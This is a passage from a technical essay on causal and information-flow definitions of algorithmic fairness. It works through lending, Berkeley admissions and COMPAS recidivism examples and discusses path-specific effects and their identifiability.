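This would be a poor measure of fairness. If 98% of applicants belong to one group, the attacker does best by always guessing that group, and the probability can stay at 0.98 whether the program rejects some of the minority or all of them. Teuber and Beckert therefore calculate the probability V as if all n groups were the same size, and prove that S = n · V − 1. The result does not depend on the groups' actual sizes, so discrimination against a small minority counts as much as discrimination against half the population.

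### A credit score that depends on age

Teuber and Beckert apply the measure to lending programs that use a credit score from 1 to 10 and the applicant's age in ten bands, numbered 0 to 9. A score-only program accepts anyone with a score of at least 8. An age-adjusted program requires a score of at least 8 from applicants in band 6 and above, but only 6 from younger applicants. If age and score are unrelated and all scores are equally common, the score-only program has a spread of 0. The age-adjusted program has a spread of 0.2, because age changes the decision only for scores of 6 and 7.

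They then add a causal model in which the score is the sum of the applicant's income, from 0 to 9, and a value for the area where they live. The area value is a random whole number between −1 and 5 for applicants in band 6 and above, and between −3 and 3 for younger ones, so older applicants score 2 points higher on average. This reverses the ranking of the programs, with a spread of 0.27 for the score-only program and 0.23 for the age-adjusted one.

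The score-only program accepts 40% of older applicants but only 21% of younger ones, because it passes on the advantage of living in a better area. The age-adjusted program requires 2 more points from older applicants, which exactly offsets their average advantage, so it accepts 40% of each group. It still has a spread of 0.23 because the model draws the area an applicant would live in when old separately from the area they would live in when young, so the same person may be lucky in one draw and unlucky in the other.

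### Proving that software ignores an attribute

The equivalence lets an auditor use existing security tools to check fairness. Teuber and Beckert did this with the German government's published software for calculating the wage tax that employers withhold from salaries. The program also calculates church tax, so it takes each employee's religion as an input, and a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax. Testing every case is impossible because the program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer. It has about 1,500 lines of code and reuses many of its intermediate variables.

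Teuber and Beckert ran Joana, an automatic tool for analysing information flow, on the versions for 2015 to 2023 and proved that religion has no influence on the wage tax in any of them. Unlike the ad experiments, this result covers every possible input. But the proof applies only to the program and uses no causal model. If employers paid members of one religion less, those employees' wage tax would differ too, and the analysis would still correctly find no fault in the software.

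*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives a method for checking classifiers whose inner workings and causal equations are unknown. The checker needs a causal graph and the classifier's outputs. To test an attribute's influence, the checker changes the attribute's value, deletes every variable it affects, and runs the classifier on the remaining variables. The checker then uses formal rules to establish that nothing in the reduced record depends on the attribute.

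In one example, a classifier gives a married man a 60% probability of a loan based on his gender, test score, degree, income and work experience. To test what would have happened if he had been divorced, the checker drops income and work experience, because marital status may affect them. The probability is still 60%, so the classifier passes.

The method has the advantage of not needing equations, but it discards the evidence that the attribute's descendants carry about the background variables. In the insurer's case, engine power is an effect of gender, so the checker would have to judge every driver without it. The prediction for an aggressive driver would probably change, and the fair rule could fail the check. The method works best when the classifier relies mainly on variables that the attribute cannot affect.

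### Counterfactual fairness and equal acceptance rates

Demographic parity is much simpler than counterfactual fairness. It requires only that decisions have the same distribution in every group. For example, a bank must accept the same share of men and women, and anyone with the bank's records can check this without a causal model.

Noninterference implies demographic parity if the public inputs are independent of the group. The acceptance rate of group g is then the sum of P(l) over the public inputs l for which the program accepts g. Noninterference makes the set of such inputs the same for every group, and independence makes P(l) the same, so the rates are equal. Teuber and Beckert later withdrew a companion result about permitted exceptions, but this one still holds. Without independence, the rates can differ. The engine-only rule satisfies noninterference but has surcharge rates of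 67% and 31%.

The converse is false even with independence. Teuber and Beckert describe a bank that receives requests for loans of 1 to 10 units, all equally common. It grants only small loans, up to 5, to applicants of one gender and only larger loans to applicants of the other. Every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different, so the fairness spread is 1, the worst possible value, even though both genders have an acceptance rate of 50%.

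Despite such examples, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two requirements are roughly equivalent. The half of their argument that derives demographic parity from counterfactual fairness is mostly sound. They assume that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. By Lemma 4, a counterfactually fair rule gives a noninterfering Q, and the argument about acceptance rates then applies to Q.

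Silva accepts this for simple models but points out that the independence is an extra assumption, not part of the definition. A rule based on the mother's race is counterfactually fair with respect to the applicant's race but can still produce very unequal acceptance rates, as can a rule that uses permitted paths.

The other half of the argument is the controversial one. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that a trivial modification turns any predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They take the prediction, declare it to be the person's background variable u, and let the new predictor output u. Demographic parity guarantees that u is independent of the attribute, as a background variable should be in their framework. Setting the attribute to another value does not change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

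Applied to the bank, this construction treats "would be accepted" as a fixed trait of each applicant that gender does not affect. For that to be true, a woman who asked for 3 units and got them would have asked for more than 5 if she had been a man. Nothing in the bank's records or in common sense supports this. It is like satisfying delimited release by declaring the program's own output to be the quantity it may release, which would make every program secure.

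Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that a predictor with demographic parity may violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. The case of a given model is the one that matters in practice, because an insurer cannot choose how gender affects engine power. Silva argues that Rosenblatt and Witter mistake a mathematical construct for a real cause.

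His own counterexample does not need a perverse rule like the bank's. In it, everyone has two potential scores, X0 if A = 0 and X1 if A = 1, each normally distributed with variance 1 and with means of, say, 0 and 2. The predictor subtracts the group mean from the actual score, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups and it satisfies demographic parity.

Suppose a person with A = 0 has a score of 1 and a prediction of 1. Had A been 1, their prediction would have had mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two potential scores. If ρ = 1, the prediction would still have been 1, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0, the prediction would have been independent of their actual score. We cannot learn ρ from any data set, even one from a randomised experiment on A, because we never observe both scores for the same person.

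The age-adjusted lending program has the same problem. It accepts 40% of each age group but has a spread of 0.23. Suppose we change the causal model so that the area where a person would live when old is always worth exactly 2 points more than the area where they would live when young. The distribution of ages, incomes, areas and scores stays the same, but the spread falls to 0. Equal acceptance rates therefore imply counterfactual fairness for this program only under an assumption about how the area where each person would live when young is related to the area where they would live when old.

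Silva notes that some models build in such an assumption. In the insurer's model, a single number for aggressiveness determines a driver's engine power under both genders. Any linear score based on engine power and gender that has the same distribution for both genders must then be a function of aggressiveness alone, which makes it counterfactually fair. A non-linear rule can still have the same distribution for both genders without being counterfactually fair. For example, the insurer could surcharge drivers of gender 0 with an aggressiveness of 57 or more and drivers of gender 1 with an aggressiveness of 43 or less. This rule would surcharge drivers at 44 of the 101 possible values in each group, but it would treat individuals absurdly.

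Silva is therefore right that neither requirement implies the other, but Rosenblatt and Witter's result still provides a useful test. If the background is independent of the attribute, unequal acceptance rates prove that a rule is not counterfactually fair, whatever the rest of the causal model. Equal rates do not show whether the rule is counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter also recommend a simple way to achieve demographic parity, converting each person's rank within their group into the same rank in the whole population. In their tests, this kept the order of people within each group, which they count in its favour, whereas the methods designed for counterfactual fairness shuffled it. The method would make the insurer's premiums fully counterfactually fair, because a driver's rank by engine power within their gender is also their rank by aggressiveness. It would not do the same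 for the lender with separately drawn areas, because an applicant near the top of the younger group might have been in the middle of the older one. An analyst who uses the method to achieve counterfactual fairness is assuming that people would keep their rank if they changed groups, which is itself a causal model.

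## Berkeley admissions: permitted and forbidden paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids a protected attribute from affecting a decision by any route. Some of these effects may be acceptable, and the usual illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women who applied for autumn 1973 were less likely than men to get in, largely because they tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. Whether that was unfair depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through the choice of department.

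### The 1973 figures

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the data in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Berkeley admitted 44.3% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. But each department made its own decisions, and the gap mostly vanishes when we look at departments one at a time. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives these figures for six of them:

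| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

(DePaul's page prints 835 men for department A, but this must be a slip, since R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives a total of 2,691 men.)

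Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, but the six together admitted 44.5% of male applicants and only 30.4% of female applicants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted most applicants, while only 7% of the women did. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* calculates that 39% of men and 43% of women would have been admitted if both groups had applied to the six departments in the same proportions and each department had kept its admission rates for men and women.

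Bickel and colleagues found a significant difference in few of the university's departments, and these favoured women about as often as men. After allowing for which departments people applied to, they found a small but significant advantage for women. Many retellings add that somebody sued Berkeley, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that a search for the court case found nothing.

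### Is the department route acceptable?

A causal graph of these admissions has arrows from sex to department and from department to admission, and perhaps one directly from sex to admission. The direct arrow stands for committees that treat a woman differently from a man with the same record in the same department. Department is a mediator, a variable through which sex affects admission.

Counterfactual fairness requires that sex have no effect on admission through the two routes combined. Suppose a woman applied to department F and was rejected, but would have applied to A and been admitted if she had been a man. Her rejection is then unfair under this definition, even if nobody on the committee knew her sex.

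In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) do not consider the effect of sex through department choice unfair. The applicants chose their departments, and a committee can only judge the people who apply to it. To cancel the effect, the crowded departments would have to set a lower standard for women than for men competing for the same places.

Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, think that the outcome can still be unfair. They quote Bickel and colleagues' own conclusion that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that are more crowded, have less money and often lead to worse jobs. Applicants have some control over which department they choose, but none over the gender norms they grew up with or how few women they saw in a profession.

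Part of this disagreement is about who is responsible. A committee that ignores sex hasn't discriminated, whatever led women to apply to it. But the university decides how many places each department has, and the arrow from department to admission reflects that decision as much as the applicants' choices. If Berkeley had kept departments small because they attracted women, few people would call the path through department acceptable. The admission figures would be the same whatever the reason for the departments' sizes, so they can't show whether the path should be permitted.

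### Splitting an effect by path

To forbid one path and permit another, we need to measure the effect along each. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute's changed value is passed along the chosen arrows and its original value along all the others.

Here is an invented example. Let A = 1 for women and 0 for men. Let M be how competitive the applicant's department is, q the applicant's qualifications, and Y the applicant's score for admission, with

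M = 1 + 2A,
Y = 10 + q − 2M − A.

Women apply to more competitive departments, which costs them points, and committees also dock them one point for being women. There are four ways to feed the two values of A into these equations:

| Sex that determines the department | Sex that the committee sees | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Male | 1 | 8 + q |
| Male | Female | 1 | 7 + q |
| Female | Male | 3 | 4 + q |
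| Female | Female | 3 | 3 + q |

The total effect of being a woman is −5, the difference between the first and last rows. To find the direct effect, we change the sex that the committee sees and leave the department as it would be for a man. The score falls from 8 + q to 7 + q, so the direct effect is −1. Letting the department change as well lowers the score to 3 + q, so the effect through department is −4.

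If the direct path is forbidden and the department path is permitted, a woman's corrected score is 4 + q, which is what a man with her qualifications would get in her department. If both paths are forbidden, as under counterfactual fairness, her corrected score is 8 + q.

Chiappa and Gillam write the outcome in the second row as Y_a(M(a′)), the value of Y when A is a on the direct path and M is whatever it would have been under a′. The second and third rows describe people who count as male on one path and female on the other. A programmer can do this in software by changing a secret's value for one line that reads it and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. For people, we have to compute the missing rows from the equations. Whether data could supply them instead is a separate problem.

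In this model each path has the same effect whichever way we measure it, because the equations are additive. If committees instead docked women M points, bias would be worse in competitive departments. The direct effect would be −1 for a woman in a department with M = 1 and −3 for one with M = 3. Adding back one point for every woman would leave those in departments with M = 3 two points short, so a fair correction has to recompute each person's score in her own department.

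In larger graphs, we apply the same rule backwards from the outcome. For each cause of the outcome, we use the changed value if the arrow from it lies on a chosen path and the original value otherwise, then repeat this for the causes of that cause. A variable may need two values at once. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) describes a college whose applicants' race affects their educational opportunities. Opportunities affect test scores both through applicants' preparation and directly, for example through coaching. To isolate the coaching path, we compute the test score from the opportunities the applicant would have had with another race, but from the preparation she actually has, which depends on her actual opportunities.

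### Fairness along chosen paths

Chiappa and Gillam call a decision path-specifically counterfactually fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. This is equivalent to counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair, and every decision satisfies it if no path is.

When the only forbidden path is the direct one, the requirement is much easier to check. An auditor takes an applicant's file, changes the sex, keeps the department and the qualifications, and checks whether the decision changes. This is the noninterference test, with department and qualifications as public inputs. The auditor doesn't need to know why women choose certain departments, because the requirement concerns only the committee's rule. A university can therefore prove it meets the requirement even if people dispute the rest of the causal model,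 provided they agree that the information on file carries no forbidden influence.

They often won't agree. A permitted variable may lie downstream of a forbidden one, and its value then mixes acceptable and unacceptable influences. Suppose an office uses a test score M, which underrates women by 2 points, and the number L of advanced courses each applicant has taken. Schools let students with higher test scores take more courses, and women choose to take one more than men with the same score. The office's score Y also docks women a point:

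M = 6 + r − 2A,
L = M + s + A,
Y = M + L − A.

Here r is ability and s is appetite for courses, and both average zero. The office accepts the effect of women's choice of courses but not the test bias or the docked point. A woman with r = 1 and s = 0 has a test score of 5, six courses and a final score of 10. She chose to add one of those courses, but she would have had two more if the test had been fair.

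The easiest response is to discard the contaminated variables. Chiappa and Gillam criticise Nabi and Shpitser's earlier method for averaging over both M and L, which in this example would give every woman the same score. They also criticise Kilbertus and colleagues' method, which would reweight the variables until the test cancelled out. Here that gives the rule L − M, or s + A, so able applicants would get no credit for their ability.

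Chiappa and Gillam correct the variables instead. Their method is the three-step counterfactual calculation, with the intervention limited to the forbidden arrows:

1. Infer the background. Her test score gives r = 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and her courses give s = 6 − 5 − 1 = 0.
2. Set A to 0 on the arrows from sex to the test and from sex to the final score. Leave A at 1 on the arrow from sex to courses.
3. Recompute. Her corrected test score is 7, her corrected number of courses is 7 + 0 + 1 = 8, and her final score is 15.

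A man with the same r and s scores 14. The woman's corrected score keeps the one-point advantage from her choice of courses and restores the five points she lost along the forbidden paths. People who disagreed about the size of the test bias would give her different corrected scores.

For nonlinear models, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to infer the background factors. Tian, He and colleagues (2024), in *SPARC*, note that researchers had tested such methods only on tabular data, and propose one for medical images. They permit a patient's sex to affect a diagnosis through the disease, but not through features of a chest X-ray unrelated to the disease. They mask the image until a second network, given the true diagnosis, can no longer predict the patient's sex. They prove that this is enough to remove the forbidden effect in their graph. However, the condition restricts correlation,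 so it can replace a restriction on influence only if the graph is right, and theirs omits background factors for simplicity.

### Permitted categories

A permitted mediator looks much like a declassified quantity. Berkeley's committees may use the department, which reveals something about sex, just as a login program may reveal whether a password guess was correct. One could therefore try to apply delimited release, with the department as the released quantity e. The male and female versions of an applicant would then have to get the same decision whenever both would have applied to the same department.

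This condition is much too weak in the invented admissions model. Every woman there applies to a department with M = 3 and would have applied to one with M = 1 if she had been a man. The two versions never agree on the released quantity, so the condition never applies, and committees could deduct a hundred points from women's scores without violating it. Path-specific fairness would rule out the penalty because it holds the woman's own department fixed.

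Teuber and Beckert encountered a related problem with a condition they call restricted information flow. It uses a function R(g, u) to sort inputs into categories, where g is the group and u is the unprotected input, and requires a program P to satisfy P(g1, u) = P(g2, u) whenever R(g1, u) = R(g2, u). They claimed that if g and u are independent, a program that meets this condition must accept the same share of each group within each category.

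Marco Favier sent them a counterexample, which they published in a correction. There are two groups, A and B, and u is true or false with equal probability. The program returns u for people in category 0 and the opposite of u for people in category 1:

| Group | u | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 0 | Accept |
| A | False | 1 | Accept |
| B | True | 1 | Reject |
| B | False | 0 | Reject |

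For either value of u, changing the group also changes the category. The condition therefore places no constraint on the program, which satisfies it despite accepting everyone in group A and rejecting everyone in group B within each category. Teuber and Beckert withdrew restricted information flow as a way to guarantee equal rates within categories, along with a similar condition that allows the program to use the group in specified cases. Their results on fairness spread and causal models are unaffected.

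The counterexample also shows a weakness of path-specific fairness, which the program satisfies if we permit the path through the category. The program uses the group only to find the category, so changing the group while holding u and the category fixed never changes the decision. But u and the category together determine the group, so the permitted path carries all the information the program needs to discriminate. A university could exploit the same weakness by closing the departments that women prefer, because sex would still affect admission only through department. Before permitting a path, we need to judge both how the attribute affects the mediator and how the decision maker uses the mediator.

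### Holding the permitted variable fixed

Teuber and Beckert's other way to permit a path, which the correction does not affect, is to add the permitted variable to the program as a public input, so that it keeps its value when the group changes. They apply this to their lending example, in which older applicants tend to score higher because they live in better areas. A lender might accept the effect of area because the property serves as collateral for the loan.

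| Program | Fairness spread, area path forbidden | Fairness spread, area path permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Same minimum score for everyone | 0.27 | 0 |
| Higher minimum score for older applicants | 0.23 | 0.19 |

With the area fixed, changing an applicant's age no longer changes their score, so the program with one minimum for everyone treats them identically at any age. The age-adjusted program still treats older applicants differently if their score is 6 or 7, and about 19% of applicants have one of these scores. When the area could also change, an applicant with an income of 3 and an area value of 2 had a score of 5, but if older, they might have lived in an area worth 5 and got the loan with a score of 8.

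The second program's adjustment makes it the fairer program if the lender must cancel the effect of area, but the less fair one if area is allowed to count. The programs and applicants are the same in both cases, and only the judgement about the path through area differs.

Holding a permitted variable fixed works here because age affects the area only in the permitted way. It would go wrong in the example with the test and the courses. If we correct the woman's test score to 7 but hold her courses at six, her final score is 13. That score leaves out the two courses she lost because of the biased test. Chiappa and Gillam's correction restores them.

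### Influence through an intermediary

Security researchers also have a definition that restricts the route information can take. Suppose a system has a secret user H, a public user L and a censor D, who decides what L may learn about H. Information may pass from H to D and from D to L, but not directly from H to L. Such a policy is called intransitive because the first two permissions don't imply the third.

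Goguen and Meseguer's original test is too strict for this policy. It deletes the commands of everyone who may not influence L directly and requires L to see no difference. If H issues h, then D issues d, then H issues h again, the test deletes both of H's commands and requires L to see what it would have seen if D had acted alone, so D cannot release anything about H.

Haigh and Young (1987) changed which commands the test deletes. Van der Meyden (2007) explains in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* that their version keeps any command that could belong to a chain of permitted influences ending at L. It keeps the first h because d comes after it and could pass information about it to L, but deletes the second h because D does nothing afterward. L may therefore learn that H acted before D did, but not that H acted again. Rushby (1992) endorsed this definition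 in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, but argued that Haigh and Young's theorem for proving that a system satisfies it was incorrect.

The Berkeley graph with the direct arrow from sex to admission forbidden has the same shape, with sex as H, department as D and admission as L. Both rules restrict the route but not how much travels along it, whereas delimited release restricts what gets out. However, D in the security policy is a party that can refuse to pass something on, while a department choice carries whatever influence sex has on it without any such check.

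Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, argues that Haigh and Young's definition lets through information that no intermediary could have supplied. Suppose two secret users, H1 and H2, each have their own censor, D1 and D2, and both censors report to L. H1 acts, then H2, then D1, then D2. The definition keeps all four commands in order, so it allows L to see which secret user acted first, which neither censor could have reported.

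Yet D1 knows only that H1 acted before D1 did, and D2 knows only that H2 acted before D2 did. Even if the censors pooled their knowledge, they could not tell whether H1 or H2 acted first. So L has learned something that cannot have come from its only permitted sources.

Van der Meyden's alternative definitions track the most each party could know. When somebody acts, they can pass on only what they are permitted to know at that moment or, in a stricter version, only what they have observed. The stricter version forbids a censor from forwarding an email attachment without opening it. He shows that the stricter version implies the other, which in turn implies Haigh and Young's condition.

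In a structural causal model, by contrast, this leak requires another arrow in the graph. What L sees is a function of its direct causes, so if it depends on the order of H1's and H2's actions, something other than the two censors' reports must be a direct cause of it. Someone who drew the graph from the official policy would leave that arrow out and wrongly conclude that all influence ran through the censors. The same could happen at Berkeley if, for example, committees guessed applicants' sex from their letters of recommendation and the graph left out the letters.

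### What the constraints cost

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens if a college adopts these definitions as rules for choosing students. Their college can admit a fixed share of applicants and sees only each applicant's race and test score. Its stakeholders all want more graduates. They differ in how much they value diversity, but none of them wants a less diverse class. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder prefers some other policy within the admissions limit.

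"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense in which almost every point on a page misses a given line. The policies that are not dominated all use one cut-off for each race. Path-specific fairness requires the average decision for each kind of applicant to stay the same when we change race along the forbidden paths. Cut-offs chosen to meet this requirement for one kind of applicant will meet it for another kind only by coincidence.

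The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants of the same race and on whether admitting any given applicant is worthwhile. It also assumes that the benefit of admitting an applicant and the applicants' counterfactual scores both vary continuously, so that large numbers of applicants are not tied. Finally, the fairness condition must apply separately to at least two kinds of applicant.

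In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of race or test score. To see why, suppose there are two races, 0 and 1, applicants score either high or low, and anyone might have had either score if their race had been different.

1. Let high scorers of race 1 have the best chance of admission, say 60%.
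2. Had they been of race 0, some would have scored high and some low. Their average chance must still be 60%. Nobody has a better chance than that, so high and low scorers of race 0 must each have exactly 60%.
3. Low scorers of race 1 would have had a chance of 60% as members of race 0, whatever their score. They must therefore have a 60% chance now.

Nilforoshan and colleagues report the same lottery when they forbid only the path from race through opportunities to the test score. This result is harder to follow, because in their worked calculation for that path the committee still sees the applicant's actual race. The steps above would then equalise chances only among applicants of the same race. The test score would still be useless, which is the more damaging part of the result.

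Nilforoshan and colleagues also describe an exception. If being of another race would shift every applicant's test score by the same amount, a college can satisfy the definition without a lottery by setting cut-offs that differ by exactly that amount. The insurer's model has a uniform shift of this kind, as do the linear models that Chiappa and Gillam use to explain their method. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such shifts are rare in practice, because race would affect different people's scores in different ways. If they are right, the textbook examples make these definitions look far more usable than they are.

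The lottery result also covers only definitions that compare people with exactly the same race and test score. It does not cover versions that average over broader groups, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, although the policies they allow are usually still dominated. Forbidding only the direct path avoids the lottery, because the college then has to ignore race but can use the test score as it likes.

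Two later papers mostly extend the criticism. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) accepts the result and proposes judging a policy by the causal effect of its decisions on people's lives. A range of undominated policies can score perfectly on this measure. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) gives an example in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair, and finds a similar problem with the path-specific version.

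A defender of the causal definitions can reply that the theorem assumes stakeholders who care only about graduates and diversity. It leaves out anyone who believes that an applicant is wronged when prejudice lowers her score, whatever the effect on the size and make-up of the class. This is a fair reply to the claim that constrained policies are dominated, since any moral constraint can worsen outcomes. It is a weaker defence of the lottery, which gives the applicant the same chance as everyone else but does not restore the place she lost to prejudice.

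## Recidivism scores: path effects that data cannot determine

In the Berkeley example we could calculate the effect along each path because we made up the equations. A court or a university has only records and perhaps some experimental results. A quantity is identifiable if we can compute it from the available data, given the assumed causal graph. Some path-specific effects are not identifiable even if the graph is correct, everyone agrees on which paths to forbid, and the data are unlimited.

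### Constraining the direct effect of race

COMPAS, a tool created by the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts across the United States use it to help decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, along with their age, gender, race, prior convictions and whether they reoffended within two years.

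Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, used records of black and white defendants to predict reoffending. Their graph contains race A, prior convictions M, age and gender C, and reoffending Y. Race can affect Y directly or through prior convictions. For illustration, they permit the path through convictions and forbid the direct one. They justify this choice with a 1996 employment discrimination ruling in which an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

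Records can determine an effect even when the raw figures mislead. Nabi and Shpitser invent a group of job applicants, half of them men, in which 99% of the men and 1% of the women have a prior conviction. Employers hire 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women the figures are 1% and 5%. A conviction therefore lowers the chance of being hired for both men and women. Yet overall, employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and employers prefer men. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of applicants with one and 12.5% of those without. We can calculate these figures because the records include gender, the only thing that affects both convictions and hiring.

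The direct effect of race on reoffending is computable in a similar way. With a for black and a′ for white, it is

Σ over m and c of [E(Y | a, m, c) − E(Y | a′, m, c)] · P(m | a′, c) · P(c).

We compare black and white defendants of the same age and gender with the same prior convictions, then average the gaps in reoffending, weighting each number of convictions by how common it is among white defendants. The records contain every term in this formula, but the formula is correct only if nothing outside the records affects both convictions and reoffending. Heavy policing of some neighbourhoods could easily affect both, since it would raise the number of past convictions and the chance of being caught again.

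Assuming there is no such factor, Nabi and Shpitser estimated the direct effect as an odds ratio of 1.3. By this estimate, a white defendant with a 40% chance of reoffending would have had a 46% chance if they had been black with the same record. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no direct effect, and they required it to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. Their prediction model combined many small decision trees. The fitting procedure draws candidate models at random, favouring those that fit the data well, and they discarded every candidate whose direct effect was outside this range.

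The unconstrained model predicted reoffending correctly for 67.8% of defendants who were not in its training data, compared with 66.4% for the constrained model and 64.0% for a model fitted without race. The constraint limits only the average effect, so race could still raise the prediction for some defendants and lower it for others. This may be why the constrained model was more accurate than the one fitted without race.

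Nabi and Shpitser treat the constrained model as describing a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one. New defendants come from the real world, so the method ignores their recorded values for any variable whose distribution the constraint changed, and averages over the values it might have had in the fair world. Chiappa and Gillam criticised this averaging. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) aims to remove some of the method's limitations.

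Nabi and Shpitser also tried to measure the bias in Northpointe's own scores. They didn't have the company's formula, so they fitted a model that predicted whether a defendant's score was high from convictions, age and gender, leaving out race because Northpointe doesn't use it. They estimated a direct effect of 2.1 and called their best guess at the tool "severely discriminatory". This number is hard to interpret, because if a score depends only on convictions, age and gender, the two expectations in the formula are equal and the direct effect must be 1. But their calculation only required the fitted score to hold on average across the races, so it could produce a direct effect of race that the score itself did not have.

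A later analysis of the same data, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), found that the direct effect of race hardly mattered for predicting reoffending. The indirect effect mattered most, accounting for about 12% of a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by risk.

### The recanting witness

The direct path has its own arrow out of race. A forbidden path is much harder to isolate if it shares a variable with a permitted one.

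Suppose race A affects the neighbourhood W where a person lives, and the neighbourhood affects a court's risk rating Y in two ways. Police patrol some neighbourhoods heavily, so people there get more convictions V for the same behaviour, and the court counts convictions. The court also counts the neighbourhood directly, because people reoffend more where there are few jobs. The graph is A → W → V → Y, with another arrow from W to Y. We forbid the path through convictions and permit the direct path from neighbourhood to rating.

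To measure the effect of the forbidden path on someone with A = 0, we need the rating they would get with their actual neighbourhood but the convictions they would have had in the neighbourhood where they would have lived with A = 1. The neighbourhood variable W must therefore have two values at once for the same person. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who tells one story and then another. The college example in the previous section, where race affected applicants' opportunities, has a graph of the same shape, with opportunities as the witness.

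In principle, an experimenter could give anyone any combination of neighbourhood and convictions and see what rating the court assigned. But she would not know which combination a particular person would have had as a member of another race, because each person is observed as a member of only one.

Avin and colleagues prove that this matters by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the path effect. The numbers below are theirs, and the labels come from the invented example. Everyone in the first model, which we call the switching model, would live in the other kind of neighbourhood if their race were different, while only a third of people would in the second, the sticky model. The table shows how heavily police patrol each person's neighbourhood.

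| Share of people | Switching model, A = 0 | Switching model, A = 1 | Sticky model, A = 0 | Sticky model, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Light | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| One third | Heavy | Light | Heavy | Light |
| One third | Heavy | Light | Light | Light |

The rest is the same in both models. Everyone in a heavily policed neighbourhood has a conviction, and nobody else does. The court gives a high-risk rating to anyone who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood or has a conviction, and to a random half of everyone else.

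No experiment can distinguish the two models. If an experimenter set A to 0 for everyone, two thirds of people would live in heavily policed neighbourhoods in both models, and the court would rate five sixths of people as high risk. If she set A to 1, one third would live in such neighbourhoods and the court would rate two thirds as high risk. If she set neighbourhoods or convictions directly, the ratings would follow the same rules in both models.

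Suppose we change the race of people with A = 0 along the forbidden path only. In the switching model, the third who live in lightly policed neighbourhoods would have had a conviction, so the share the court rates as high risk would rise from 5/6 to 1, and the effect of the path is 1/6. In the sticky model, that third would have lived in lightly policed neighbourhoods anyway and would still have no conviction, so the effect is 0. The court's rule is fair along the forbidden path in the sticky model and unfair in the switching model, and no data can determine which model is right.

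Avin and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects two variables in the graph, a path-specific effect is computable from experiments exactly when the graph has no recanting witness. They illustrate this with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics and headaches with painkillers, and both treatments may affect survival. We can't compute how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches in the paper's graph affect survival only through painkillers.

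Pearl's do-calculus, the standard set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions, does not cover path-specific effects, as Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) point out in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*.

Linear models do not have this problem. If W = U + 2A, changing A shifts everyone's W by exactly 2, so we can calculate either value of W from the other. The insurer's premiums were easy to correct because of the same kind of uniform shift, which Nilforoshan and colleagues considered rare.

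### Running the program twice

If the switching model were a program, a programmer could find the path's effect in a few minutes. She would run the line that computes the neighbourhood once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, using the same random seed so that the program made the same random choices both times. She would then pass one result to the line that computes convictions and the other to the line that computes the rating. Avin and colleagues note that every counterfactual statement is definitely true or false once we know the equations and the background variables. In a program, these are the code and the seed.

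Like the experimenter, a tester who could not read the code or control the seed could not tell the two models apart, because they produce the same distribution of outputs for every input. Probabilistic noninterference compares only these distributions, so either both models satisfy it or neither does.

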